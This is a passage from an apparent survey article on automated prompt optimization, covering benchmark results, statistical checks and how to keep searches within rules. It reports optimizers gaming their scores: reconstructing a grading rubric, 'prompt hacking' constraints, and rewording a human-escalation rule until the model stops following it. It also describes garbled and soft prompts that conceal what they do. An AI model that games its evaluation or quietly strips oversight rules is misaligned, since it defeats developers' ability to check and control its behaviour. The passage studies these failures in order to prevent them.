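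The study also compared two kinds of feedback for the proposer model. Searches gained an average of 0.075 on 120 test tasks when the model received separate feedback on links, relevance and support, but lost an average of 0.021 when it received a single combined number. The study ran only two searches of each kind, but the difference suggests a trade-off. Detailed feedback may help the search, but it also let GEPA reconstruct the rubric in Yang and Li's experiment.

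Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA and SkillOpt on two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows how many percentage points the resulting prompts and the hand-written prompt gained or lost relative to the one-line seed. Scores are $F_1$ for the Wikipedia questions and exact match for mathematics.

| Task and model | GEPA | SkillOpt | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions, DeepSeek | −0.6 | −6.2 | −2.1 |
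| Wikipedia questions, Qwen | 0.0 | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek | +5.6 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen | +7.6 | +3.6 | +4.0 |

GEPA clearly helped with mathematics on both models. On Qwen it produced 22 recoveries and only 3 regressions, though the longer prompt increased tokens per question by 63%. On the Wikipedia questions nothing beat the one-line seed, and GEPA's search for Qwen returned that seed. GEPA's own large gain on questions from the same dataset is compatible with this result, because that system had to find the right articles, whereas here each question came with the necessary paragraphs.

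SkillOpt's results show that a gain in validation score may not carry over to test data. On the Wikipedia questions, its validation score for Qwen rose from 0.620 to 0.776, but the test score fell. With DeepSeek, it accepted an instruction to include qualifying phrases in answers, which made them longer and lowered their $F_1$. On mathematics, its validation score rose by 6 points, no more than chance alone would typically produce, and its test score rose by only 0.4 points.

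*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimizers on eight models with 559 chess puzzles. Some searches improved a model's results, while others had no effect or worsened them. Every search started from a one-sentence prompt, so part of any gain may be due to the weakness of that prompt.

The chess results also show why a low score does not mean a better prompt would help much. Qwen3.8 27B solved only 8.5% of the puzzles with the starting prompt, but just 0.6% of its moves were illegal, so better formatting instructions could hardly help. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 solved 31.9% but gave illegal moves 9% of the time, although the prompt listed every legal move. Lesort and colleagues suggest that bad formatting may cause some illegal moves, and a prompt search could plausibly fix that.

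### Simple searches and fixed prompts

Even a real gain doesn't show that a complicated method was necessary. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) compared GEPA with a search much like APE, in which the proposer model gets no criticism and doesn't see its earlier prompts.

GEPA and the simple search both averaged 61.14% on six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini. The simple search used 55% fewer rollouts and cost $7.70, compared with $11.34 for GEPA. It also produced the shorter prompt on every benchmark. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA was slightly ahead, at 62.5% to 62.1%.

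The averages are tied, but the results differ between tasks. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA led by 6.0 points on questions from Wikipedia and 4.7 on a set of mathematics problems. The simple search led by 4.0 points on protecting private data and 5.0 on finding articles to check a claim. The simple search needed 7,068 rollouts to win on that last task, and Chen ran this longer search only after one with 620 rollouts had done badly. If Chen had used the shorter search's result, the simple search's average would have been about 59.6%. Most of the figures come from single runs, so they show that the simple method is competitive but not which method is better.

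On the mathematics problems, searching with more rollouts raised the validation score but lowered the test score. The largest gap between the two scores was on instruction following, where the winning prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini scored 96.7% on 30 validation examples and 51.5% on the test set. Choosing the luckiest of twenty equally good candidates would explain at most about 17 points of that gap, so the validation examples must also have been much easier.

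Singh's results favor simplicity more strongly, but the evidence is weaker. With GPT-4o mini on hard arithmetic, the seed prompt got 62.4% right and a fixed prompt with advice on solving such problems got 70.0%. MAGE, which adds a memory and other components to GEPA's loop, got 46.4%, and GEPA itself got 34.0%. However, Singh used their own version of GEPA, with 30 training problems and 50 test problems. The seed scored only 33% on the training problems, about half its test score, so the two sets probably differed considerably or were scored differently. The result is a reason to be wary of searching with very few examples, but it is weak evidence about the version of GEPA that its developers distribute.

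The deep-research study tried a fixed prompt too. It removed the memorized answers from GEPA's best prompt and kept the general rules, such as supporting each claim with its own citation. On 100 test tasks, this version achieved 57% of the full prompt's gain. The study calls this prompt a hand-written recipe and concludes that someone could have achieved most of the improvement by hand, without a search. But the rules came from the search, and the study doesn't show that a person would have thought of them beforehand.

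### Which edits help which tasks

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied individual edits instead of final prompts. They compared accuracy before and after each edit in 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy searches, covering five models and eleven datasets. The edits a search makes tend to depend on how long the prompt is and how well it is performing, so Gong and Wen gave more weight to edits that were unusual for a prompt in that state.

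Four relationships remained significant after a correction for the large number of comparisons:

| Edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adding encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning | Carrying out steps in sequence | +6.2 points |
| Adding redundant or irrelevant material | Carrying out steps in sequence | −6.0 points |
| Adding reminders such as "make sure to" | Arithmetic | −10.3 points |
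| Asking for a brief or simple answer | Logic | −8.3 points |

A plausible explanation for the last row is that a model that works out a logic problem in writing may lose accuracy if the prompt tells it to be brief. The figure for arithmetic is less reliable. The models already got about 97% of those problems right, so their accuracy had far more room to fall than to rise, and most of the effect came from one of the two datasets.

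None of this proves that the edits caused the differences. Searches usually change several things at once, and they often add reminders because a prompt is already doing badly. Gong and Wen also found that longer prompts did better on the sequential tasks, even though irrelevant material was associated with worse results on those tasks, so deleting text just to shorten a prompt could do harm. The table is most useful as a list of passages to test first when a new prompt causes regressions.

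### Deciding whether to run a search

A developer can find out quite a lot before paying for a full search:

1. Run the seed twice on the same examples and count the answers that change. A new prompt has to do better than this noise.
2. Read the errors and sort them by cause. If the output is too short, raise the limit. If each question needs a different missing fact, give the model a way to look facts up or use a stronger model. A search is more promising if the model misunderstands the task, uses the wrong format or lacks a few rules that fit in a prompt.
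3. Write a careful prompt by hand, and have a model write about twenty more from examples. Compare them all with the seed on the validation set. If the best of these is good enough, a more elaborate search may not be worth the money.
4. Check that the test set can detect the gain that would justify the work. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of examples is roughly $n \approx 8c/d^2$, where $c$ is the churn as a share of the test set. With 20% churn, a 10-point gain needs about 160 examples and a 5-point gain about 640.
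5. Run the search at least three times and use the validation set to choose one prompt. Then run that prompt, the seed and the best simple prompt on the test set on the same day, and record which model answered.
6. Count the recoveries and regressions, and read the regressions. Adopt the new prompt if the gain is larger than chance would explain, the broken cases are acceptable and the improvement is worth any extra tokens.

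With 100 test messages and 20% churn, the shop can reliably detect only gains of about 13 points or more. It may therefore want to label more messages before spending more on the search.

A strict standard also sometimes rejects prompts that are really better. Yang and Li compared two ways of choosing a prompt in 77 cases. Taking the prompt with the highest validation score gave the best result in 47 cases, and a more cautious rule did so in 37, including ties. The cautious rule often did worse because it returned to the seed prompt unnecessarily, especially in creative writing. If mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, a developer can reasonably adopt a promising prompt on weaker evidence and keep checking it in use.

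## Keeping the search within bounds

Suppose the online shop's seed prompt also contained two rules: to reply with only the category name, and to answer "human" instead whenever a customer reports an injury. If the scoring program looks for the category name anywhere in the reply, breaking the first rule doesn't lower the score. Breaking the second rule doesn't lower it either if none of the validation messages mentions an injury. A search could drop both rules from the prompt, and the checks in the previous section would still show a real gain.

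Both rules are unscored requirements. The proposer model can rewrite any sentence, so it can accidentally remove a rule that has no effect on the score. A rule that lowers the score is more likely to be lost, because candidates without it tend to score higher.

### Four rules outside the score

Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim measured the damage in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (October 2026). They fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main experiments. They ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad three times each on three tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the proposer model. HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 test whether a model can answer questions from supplied text, and IFEval tests whether it follows exact instructions.

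The seed prompt for the two question-answering tasks contained four rules, and a program could check all of them:

| Rule in the seed prompt | What the program checked |
|---|---|
| Reply with a single JSON object and nothing else | The whole output is valid JSON with the right keys |
| Cite the titles of the supporting paragraphs | Every cited title appears in the input |
| Answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text lacks the information | The answer is that word on questions without an answer |
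| Keep the answer to 20 words | The word count |

The optimizers received only the share of answers that were exactly correct, measured only on questions that had a correct answer. The scoring program took the first JSON object anywhere in the output as the answer. If there was none, it marked the answer wrong and counted all applicable rules as broken.

For each rule, Han and Kim counted the test questions on which the seed prompt's output met the rule and the new prompt's output did not, subtracted the number of opposite cases, and divided by the number of test questions. The table shows this net regression for HotpotQA, along with the other main results, under two limits on output length. All figures are averages over three searches, in percent or percentage points.

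| Measure | Token limit | Seed | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answers | 200 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| | 1,024 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| Outputs with no JSON object | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| | 1,024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Net regression, citations | 200 | | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| | 1,024 | | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Net regression, unanswerable questions | 200 | | 18.9 | 22.4 | 10.4 |
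| | 1,024 | | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Net regression, answer length | 200 | | 26.6 | 46.1 | 13.6 |
| | 1,024 | | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The main experiments used the 200-token limit. Under the criterion Han and Kim had fixed in advance, all three optimizers broke rules that the score did not measure. Almost all the damage was on HotpotQA. On SQuAD 2.0, correct answers rose from 35% to between 72% and 78%, and the new prompts handled unanswerable questions slightly better than the seed. On IFEval, the seed already scored 91%, and the searches changed almost nothing.

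### Answers that ran out of space

Violations of the three rules about content rose and fell together from one HotpotQA search to the next, which made Han and Kim suspect a single cause. They found that the new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object. When the reasoning reached the 200-token limit, the output ended before the object began, and one missing object could count as several broken rules. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 came from outputs like this. Across every experiment on the two question-answering tasks, all 1,629 outputs without a readable object were exactly 200 tokens long.

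The searches had run under the same limit. They selected prompts that lost between a seventh and almost half of the answers to it, because the answers that did fit were right so much more often.

Han and Kim then ran the same prompts again with an output limit of 1,024 tokens. Every output contained a JSON object, and the violations of the content rules almost disappeared. Accuracy rose for all three optimizers, and MIPROv2 went from last place to first.

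The searches had kept nearly all the rules, with a key phrase from the rule still in the optimized prompt in 61 of 63 cases. Regression occurred in 27 cases where the phrase had survived.

These results count against the general claim that searching for a prompt that raises one score weakens all the prompt's other instructions. With enough room to answer, the model cited no worse than with the seed prompt, recognized unanswerable questions about as well and kept its answers as short. The exception was the format rule. Even with the larger limit, the model put reasoning before the object far more often than it did with the seed prompt. With the seed prompt, it mostly just added formatting marks around the object.

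Whether the reasoning does any harm depends on the software that receives the output. A strict program rejects any reply that contains reasoning, while a tolerant one can find the object as long as the output is complete. Longer replies also cost more, and the 90th-percentile length rose from 85 tokens to between 235 and 355. A developer who controls the receiving program may do best to raise the limit and drop the rule, since the prompts that broke the rule were far more accurate.

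The study was too small to rule out subtler damage. It used a single task model, and each search could call that model only 500 times and tried between one and ten distinct prompts. Han and Kim estimate that they could reliably detect only net regressions of about 15 points or more.

### A rule that costs points

Citing real titles or stopping at 20 words doesn't make an answer less accurate, so a search gains nothing by breaking those rules. Acharya and colleagues tested a rule that did lower accuracy when the model obeyed it. They prompted Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to rate sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. The prompt also contained seven clauses of the kind found in commercial products. One of these, POLICY-1, required the model to output "ESCALATE" instead of a rating if the sentence mentioned "film" or "movie", so that a person could review it.

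The rule applied to 26% of the sentences, and the score counted every escalation as a wrong answer. A prompt that obeyed the rule and rated everything else perfectly would have scored only 74%. The same search ran three times under each of four conditions:

| Treatment of the seven clauses | Candidates that changed or deleted POLICY-1 | Score used in the search | Test score, counting required escalations as correct | Required escalations made |
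|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0% | 49.3% | 58.5% | 66.8% |
| Editable, in separate sections | 98.2% | 59.8% | 41.4% | 0.0% |
| Whole prompt editable as one text | 88.2% | 59.4% | 41.6% | 0.1% |
| Editable, with a "do not edit" instruction | 72.8% | 58.9% | 40.2% | 1.4% |

The searches that could edit the rule gained about 10 points on the score they used and lost about 17 on the one that mattered. No candidate in any condition changed the clauses on safety, tools or output format, but those clauses didn't lower the score. A safety rule that did lower it would presumably have been treated as POLICY-1 was (see "Checking the prompt against safety rules").

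When the whole prompt was a single editable text, the searches mostly reworded the rule instead of removing it. The label "POLICY-1" still appeared in 97% of those candidate prompts, yet the final prompts led to almost no escalations. Finding a rule's key phrase in a prompt, as Han and Kim did, is therefore weak evidence that the rule still works.

Locking the clause kept its wording intact, but the model followed it less often. The model made 96.5% of the required escalations with the seed prompt and 66.8% after the search. Only the surrounding text had changed, and the search had chosen that text using a score that rewarded ignoring the rule. Acharya and colleagues did not identify which edits caused the drop.

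This experiment used one task, one model and a deliberately misleading score. The score was also easy to correct, since counting required escalations as right answers would have removed any benefit from breaking the rule. A developer who can add a rule to the score should usually do that before trying to restrict the edits.

### Longer prompts and tighter rules

Searches also add rules that nobody asked for. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) looked at this while testing their search method of the same name. A judge model compares the outputs of two prompts without seeing the prompts, and a proposer model rewrites the prompt whose output lost. They compared PrefPO with TextGrad on 148 difficult requests from IFEval, such as writing a text with a minimum number of sentences. Each method rewrote every request separately.

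Averaged over intermediate and final prompts, TextGrad's prompts were 14.7 times as long as the originals, and PrefPO's were 4.7 times as long. TextGrad's extra length brought little benefit. GPT-4o, the task model, met every requirement in all 20 attempts on 84.5% of the requests with TextGrad's prompts and on 82.4% with PrefPO's, a difference well within the margin of error.

On a separate set of reasoning tasks, MIPROv2's prompts had 34% repetition and PrefPO's had 1.4%, counting repeated three-word sequences. Some of MIPROv2's repetition probably comes from its demonstrations, which tend to share a layout.

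One of the original requests was for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, with a fixed question as its last line. TextGrad's version of the prompt had 4,002 characters and PrefPO's had 350, and both passed every time. TextGrad's version told the model to check that the last character had the ASCII code 63, a question mark. It also banned quotation marks, accented letters and apostrophes, though a reader of the poem gains nothing from the ban on apostrophes.

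Singhal and colleagues call this kind of tightening prompt hacking. In another prompt, TextGrad changed a minimum of 50 sentences to "exactly 65". A judge model, GPT-4.1, flagged prompt hacking in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. GEPA's reconstruction of a grading rubric, described in "Checking that the gain is real", can similarly satisfy the criteria without serving their purpose.

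These percentages deserve caution. Singhal and colleagues were testing their own method, and nobody compared the judge's verdicts on hacking with people's. The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original requests, which no search had changed. Under its instructions, almost any unnecessary restriction on format counted as hacking, although a careful person with a limit of 300 words might well aim for 250. The difference between the two methods is large enough to take seriously, but the figures don't show that 86% of TextGrad's prompts would give users worse results.

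### Smaller edits

The easiest remedy is to ask the proposer model to change less. One variant of PrefPO adds an instruction to make minimal changes. The prompts grew to only 2.2 times the original length, and the judge flagged 31% of them, but the share of requests that passed all 20 attempts fell from 82.4% to 75.7%. In the experiment with POLICY-1, the proposer model deleted the rule in 223 of 336 candidates when it had no "do not edit" instruction. Adding the instruction stopped the deletions, but the model instead paraphrased the rule until it no longer worked.

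In *Local Prompt Optimization*, Jain and Chowdhary (2025) have the proposer model mark the words that need to change, in passages of at most five words each, before it rewrites the prompt. Adding this step to three existing search methods raised accuracy by an average of 1.5% on arithmetic and 2.3% on a set of reasoning tasks. It also gave a 6% gain on a prompt of about 8,000 tokens that a company used to choose software tools. Jain and Chowdhary say that local editing avoids regressions elsewhere in such a prompt, but they report no measurements of this.

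The proposer model places the marks, and nothing prevents it from changing words outside them. In one example, the seed was "Let's think step by step." The model marked everything except "Let's", and the search ended with a two-sentence instruction to read the problem carefully and verify each calculation. A developer could enforce the limit by choosing the passages in advance and having a program reject any candidate that differs elsewhere.

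*Modular Prompt Optimization* divides a prompt into five fixed sections and revises it section by section: role, context, task, constraints and output format. After each round of suggestions, a further step removes duplicates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the method raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 75.0% to 79.1%, while TextGrad reached 75.6%. Gains on a broader knowledge test and with a second small model ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 points. Fixed sections make changes easier to review, but the method can rewrite the constraints as freely as any other section, and the experiments measured only accuracy.

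*From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) divides the prompt into four sections and keeps the current prompt unless a candidate does better on the validation set. This blocks rewrites that lower the score, but it would not have kept POLICY-1 in the prompt, because removing that rule raised the score.

A program can also limit the size of a change. *POaaS* (2026), a service that improves prompts for small models on users' own devices, rejects an edit if the new wording is too different from the old or if the prompt has grown too much. It also leaves a prompt alone if its estimated quality is above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. These limits help prevent bloat, but similar wording can still have a different meaning. If the shop's prompt includes "Do not promise a refund", deleting "not" changes only one word but reverses the instruction.

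*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also points out that a limit on the number of edits still lets a single edit replace a large block of text, and that a limit per round still lets small changes add up over many rounds. The paper recommends recording the prompt's total length, the examples added, the cumulative change and any material copied from the evaluation, and testing the model's behaviour on a separate set of inputs.

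*Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) measures drift by behaviour instead of wording. After each rewrite, it calculates the share of previously solved examples that the new prompt gets wrong, and stops the search if that share exceeds 10%. This detects a harmful one-word edit that a similarity limit would miss, as long as the score reflects the harm.

### Rules enforced by software

Locking text is more reliable than asking for it to be kept, because the search cannot produce a candidate that changes it. The menus and feature lists described in "Search guided by a surrogate model" extend this to the whole prompt. But as the drop in escalations showed, a lock protects only the wording. If a rule is about format, a developer can also have a program enforce it on the output.

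*Control-Data Flow Separation* (Zhang, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) tested this on systems in which several model calls work together. In one system, a leader assigns sections of a scientific paper to three workers and then combines their comments into a review. A Python program reads part of the leader's output to decide which worker acts next. When TextGrad was free to edit the prompts, it rewrote the instructions for this part of the output. The program could no longer read the replies, and the share of usable runs fell to zero. The same happened with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

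In their alternative, the developer lists the permitted fields and values in code. The software generates the format instructions from that list and puts them in a part of the prompt that the search cannot edit. It checks every reply and, instead of acting on an invalid one, asks again or uses a default. The search can still rewrite all the other instructions, including those for how the leader chooses among the workers.

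With this design, every run finished without a format failure, and the reviews' overlap with human reviews rose from 31.0% with hand-written prompts to 44.4%. The locked instructions provided most of the protection against format failures. In a smaller test, they alone raised the share of usable runs from 0% to 100%. The reviews improved mainly because the proposer model received feedback on individual examples. Zhang and colleagues also stress that a valid reply can still be wrong.

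The shop could enforce its first rule with a few lines of code that accept only the four category names and "human", and query the model again after any other reply. The search would then no longer need to preserve that rule.

### Gates and penalties

If a rule has to stay in an editable prompt, a developer can test each candidate for violations. Han and Kim tried a check at the end of each search. It retested the three best candidates and accepted one only if that candidate showed no net regression on any unscored rule. Otherwise, it returned the seed prompt.

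On HotpotQA, the gate rejected all 21 candidates, so all nine searches returned the seed prompt and the entire gain in accuracy was lost. On SQuAD 2.0, the gate accepted a new prompt in five of nine searches. Average accuracy was 50% to 61%, compared with 72% to 78% without the gate.

Many of the HotpotQA violations were answers that the token limit had cut off. A developer who read a few rejected outputs would have seen this and could have raised the limit instead of discarding the prompts.

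The gate was also too strict. In three HotpotQA searches, even the seed failed when Han and Kim retested it, because one or two outcomes had changed by chance. Suppose a new prompt is no better or worse at following four rules, and that 10 outcomes change for each rule, each equally likely to be a violation or a repair. The prompt then has a 62% chance of showing no net regression on a given rule and, if the rules are independent, a 15% chance of passing all four. Allowing up to four net violations per rule raises the chance of passing all four to about 80%, and on 150 examples the gate would still usually catch a 10-point regression.

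Han and Kim's other gate worked during the search. Any output that broke a rule scored zero, and the proposer model learned which rule it had broken. These are the results on HotpotQA with the 200-token limit:

| Measure | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no gate | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Correct answers, with gate | 47.4% | 18.6% | 37.7% |
| Outputs with only the JSON object, no gate | 19.2% | 32.7% | 63.6% |
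| Outputs with only the JSON object, with gate | 73.7% | 9.5% | 78.4% |

GEPA lost 6 points of accuracy but greatly improved format, a trade many developers would accept. TextGrad lost 14 points, and its format improved less. MIPROv2 returned the seed in all six of its gated searches on the two question-answering tasks. The seed broke the format rule on more than 90% of questions, so its starting score under the gate was close to zero. Han and Kim did not establish why no candidate replaced it, but it seems sensible to repair a seed that fails most of its checks before using a gate like this.

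A score of zero treats stray formatting marks as seriously as a wrong answer. *CAPO* instead lets the developer set a limit $\tau_i$ for each kind of violation and ranks prompts by

$$J(p) = R(p) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(C_i(p) - \tau_i\big),$$

where $R(p)$ is the task score, $C_i(p)$ is the measured rate or cost of violation $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. After each round, the search updates the weight to

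$$\lambda_i + \beta\,\big(\bar{C}_i - \tau_i\big),$$

where $\bar{C}_i$ is the average over the best candidates and $\beta$ sets the size of the step. The weight cannot fall below zero or rise above a fixed maximum. It therefore grows while the best candidates exceed the limit and shrinks once they stay within it.

Suppose the limit is 2% and the weight is 0.2. Prompt A is 82% accurate and breaks the rule 12% of the time, so its value is $0.82 - 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.80$. Prompt B is 78% accurate and breaks the rule 2% of the time, so its value is 0.78 and A ranks first. If the best candidates average 12% violations and $\beta$ is 5, the weight rises to 0.7. A's value falls to 0.75, so B ranks first. With a fixed weighted score, the developer would have had to guess a suitable weight before the search.

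*CAPO*'s main tests used customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, each with two OpenAI models. The limits covered requests for human help, unnecessary tool calls and the length of the prompt. CAPO met all the limits in all six settings. GEPA and a version of ProTeGi, which combined the same measurements with equal weights, each met them all in one setting. MOPO did not meet them all in any setting, as it keeps a Pareto front, and a prompt can be on that front and still exceed the limits.

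Meeting the limits usually did not reduce accuracy. CAPO's prompt solved more tasks than the seed in four settings, the same number in one, and fewer in one airline setting, where accuracy fell from 55% to 45%. GEPA reached 65% in that setting but made far too many tool calls. Airline scores moved in steps of five points, which suggests there were only 20 test tasks, so the 10-point loss may be just two tasks. Some prompts barely met a limit, such as one that scored 104.9 for excess tool use against a limit of 105. A developer who must stay within a limit once the prompt is deployed should set a stricter one for the search.

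### Rules that seldom apply

Gates and penalties can only detect violations on examples where the rule applies. Han and Kim's ordinary validation questions all had answers, so a prompt that never led the model to admit ignorance would have shown no violations. They therefore added 50 unanswerable questions when they retested candidates.

The shop's rule about injuries needs the same treatment. Staff could write messages that report injuries in different ways, along with some that only sound similar, such as a complaint about a "badly hurt" parcel. The similar-sounding messages would show whether a prompt sends too many messages to a human. The number of messages also matters, because a prompt that handles 20 injury reports correctly could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 reports and no failures, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

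## Understanding the final prompt

A prompt can pass the tests in the last two sections and still puzzle the people who maintain it. The online shop's staff may want to know whether they can read their new prompt, whether its words describe what it makes the model do, and which of its sentences affect the model's output. A sentence can be clear and still have no effect. For example, the rule about refunds on lost parcels is easy to read and describes its own purpose, but it may make no difference if the prompt also contains an example of such a refund.

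### Prompts that nobody can read

Among the early searches that returned gibberish, *RLPrompt* had some of the best results. On seven classification tasks with 16 training examples per category, RoBERTa averaged 75.8% accuracy with the five-token prompts its network generated, compared with 68.6% with hand-written prompts and 56.7% with AutoPrompt's triggers.

In another experiment, the network searched for prompts to make GPT-2 rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment. One result was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When the network could choose only fluent text, one of its prompts for making reviews positive was "I love my life (". This constraint lowered the prompts' average perplexity from about 254,000 to 82, but the score for preserving the review's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. The fluent prompt suggests a cheerful mood but contains no instruction to keep the review's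 content. The constraint also left fewer prompts to choose from, so some loss was likely anyway.

Gibberish can also closely imitate an ordinary request, as Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) showed in *Prompts have evil twins*. They gave the open model Vicuna a request, collected 100 of its answers, and ran a gradient-guided search for another prompt that made those answers likely. They measured the distance between the original prompt $p^*$ and the new prompt $p$ as

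$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(a \mid p^*) - \log P(a \mid p)\big],$$

where $a$ is an answer to the original prompt. The distance is zero if both prompts give every answer the same probability.

One of the requests was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4 read the answers and guessed that the prompt had been "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which is at a distance of 19.4. The search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", at a distance of 3.7. These distances are in natural logarithms, so the original answers were typically about 40 times less likely with the garbled prompt than with the real one, and about 270 million times less likely with GPT-4's guess. Parts of the garbled prompt are readable. It contains "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two", a detail that GPT-4's guess left out.

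Across 100 requests, searches that started from GPT-4's guess ended closer to the original than the guess itself in 92% of cases, counting ties as half. Searches that started from arbitrary tokens ended closer than GPT-4's guess in only 54% of cases, so starting from readable text helped substantially.

Many of the garbled prompts also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues tested the 100 prompts they had found for Vicuna on models from 2023 and 2024, and used GPT-4 to rate how well each output answered the original request. Vicuna got the top rating on 71 prompts, Google's Gemini Pro on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. The prompts therefore can't depend only on quirks of a single model.

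### Why models respond to gibberish

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) made 208 such strings of ten tokens, each of which led the open model Pythia 6.9B to produce a particular piece of text. They deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the output stayed exactly the same, then tried replacing each remaining token with 10,000 common ones.

The last token of each string was almost impossible to delete or replace, and it usually leads naturally into the output. Most neighbouring pairs of tokens inside the strings never occur in the model's training text, but the pair formed by a string's last token and the output's first token is about as common as pairs in ordinary writing.

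About a fifth of the tokens had no effect. The search had to fill ten slots, so it probably filled some with arbitrary tokens. Other tokens were fillers, which had to be there but could be replaced by many unrelated tokens. The rest were keywords, which had only a few substitutes, usually with a related meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". In one string, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" changed the output from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada.

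Ordinary sentences behaved similarly. Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted an average of 61% of the tokens from passages of encyclopedia text without changing what the model wrote next. This suggests that gibberish works partly because models rely heavily on a few keywords and the last few tokens in any text. Token order matters too, since shuffling the tokens before the last one usually ruined the output.

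Melamed and colleagues had found fewer dispensable tokens in their strings. Replacing a single token with a placeholder for unknown words generally changed the model's behaviour more in a garbled prompt than in the original request. The placeholder is itself an unusual token, so it may have had a larger effect than a well-chosen substitute would. The type of model also matters. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 73% of the strings for Pythia 6.9B but only 27% of those for OLMo 7B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions.

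Later work tested whether unreadable text can carry detailed information. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) used a search to turn readable passages into noisy strings and asked open and commercial models questions about them. The models kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on a set based on school arithmetic, which means that much of the information survived in a form different models could use.

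People can partly tell which tokens matter. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, the four authors marked the tokens that looked important to them. The marked tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. But the authors had already seen the output, and predicting what an unfamiliar string will do is harder than explaining it afterwards.

### Readable words for a different task

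People often try to read a soft prompt by looking up the nearest real tokens, as Lester and colleagues did. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that these words can be fluent and completely misleading. They trained soft prompts to minimize

$$\ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - E(t) \rVert^2}{L},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the loss on the task, $E(t)$ holds the embeddings of a text $t$ that they had chosen, and $L$ is the number of tokens. The second term, with a weight $\gamma$ of 0.01, pulls the soft prompt towards the chosen text.

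"Prompt Waywardness" used GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks and chose 62 irrelevant texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. An extra term in the training objective pulled each soft prompt towards one of these texts. On the film-review task SST-2, this term lowered accuracy only from 92.4% to 91.9%, and the words nearest to the soft prompt overlapped with the chosen text by 98%. Averaged over the five tasks, the overlap was 94% and the relative loss of accuracy was 1.4%. One soft prompt that classified film reviews about as well as usual had a line of computer code as its nearest words.

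Choosing a correct description of the task didn't help either, as those soft prompts lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, about the same as the ones with irrelevant text. Khashabi and colleagues explain that infinitely many points in the embedding space have the same nearest token, and a deep network can respond to them in very different ways. They warn that a company could sell a soft prompt that discriminates against a minority when ranking job applicants, and show customers its nearest words, which describe a fair procedure.

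A prompt made of real tokens can't mislead in this way, because the model receives the same words that people read. For soft prompts, the model itself may give a better translation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) puts a trained soft prompt in place of the system prompt and asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The method builds the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that, as an ordinary prompt, best help the model predict the training data.

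Their test case was subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. One copy of Qwen2.5 7B received an instruction to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then wrote sequences of numbers. The search had to work out the instruction from the numbers alone. Loss measures how badly a prompt predicts the numbers:

| Prompt | Loss | Runs that named the animal | Answers naming the animal when the model uses the prompt |
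|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.410 | | 98% |
| None | 0.523 | | 4% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Gradient-guided token search | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| Translated soft prompt | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |

One of OPRO's prompts described a "strict numeric puzzle solver". This prompt is readable and describes the visible task reasonably well, but it misses what was special about the data. The token search produced gibberish that fitted the data better, but it didn't reveal the animal either. The translations revealed it, though that method needs white-box access, and the hidden instruction was short and simple.

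### Readable prompts that are still puzzling

Some prompts are easy to understand, but it is hard to see why they would help or which words the score depends on. EvoPrompt's best prompt for sorting questions told the model to write for non-native English speakers, and one of Das and colleagues' prompts told it to imagine being a journalist who has covered ice hockey.

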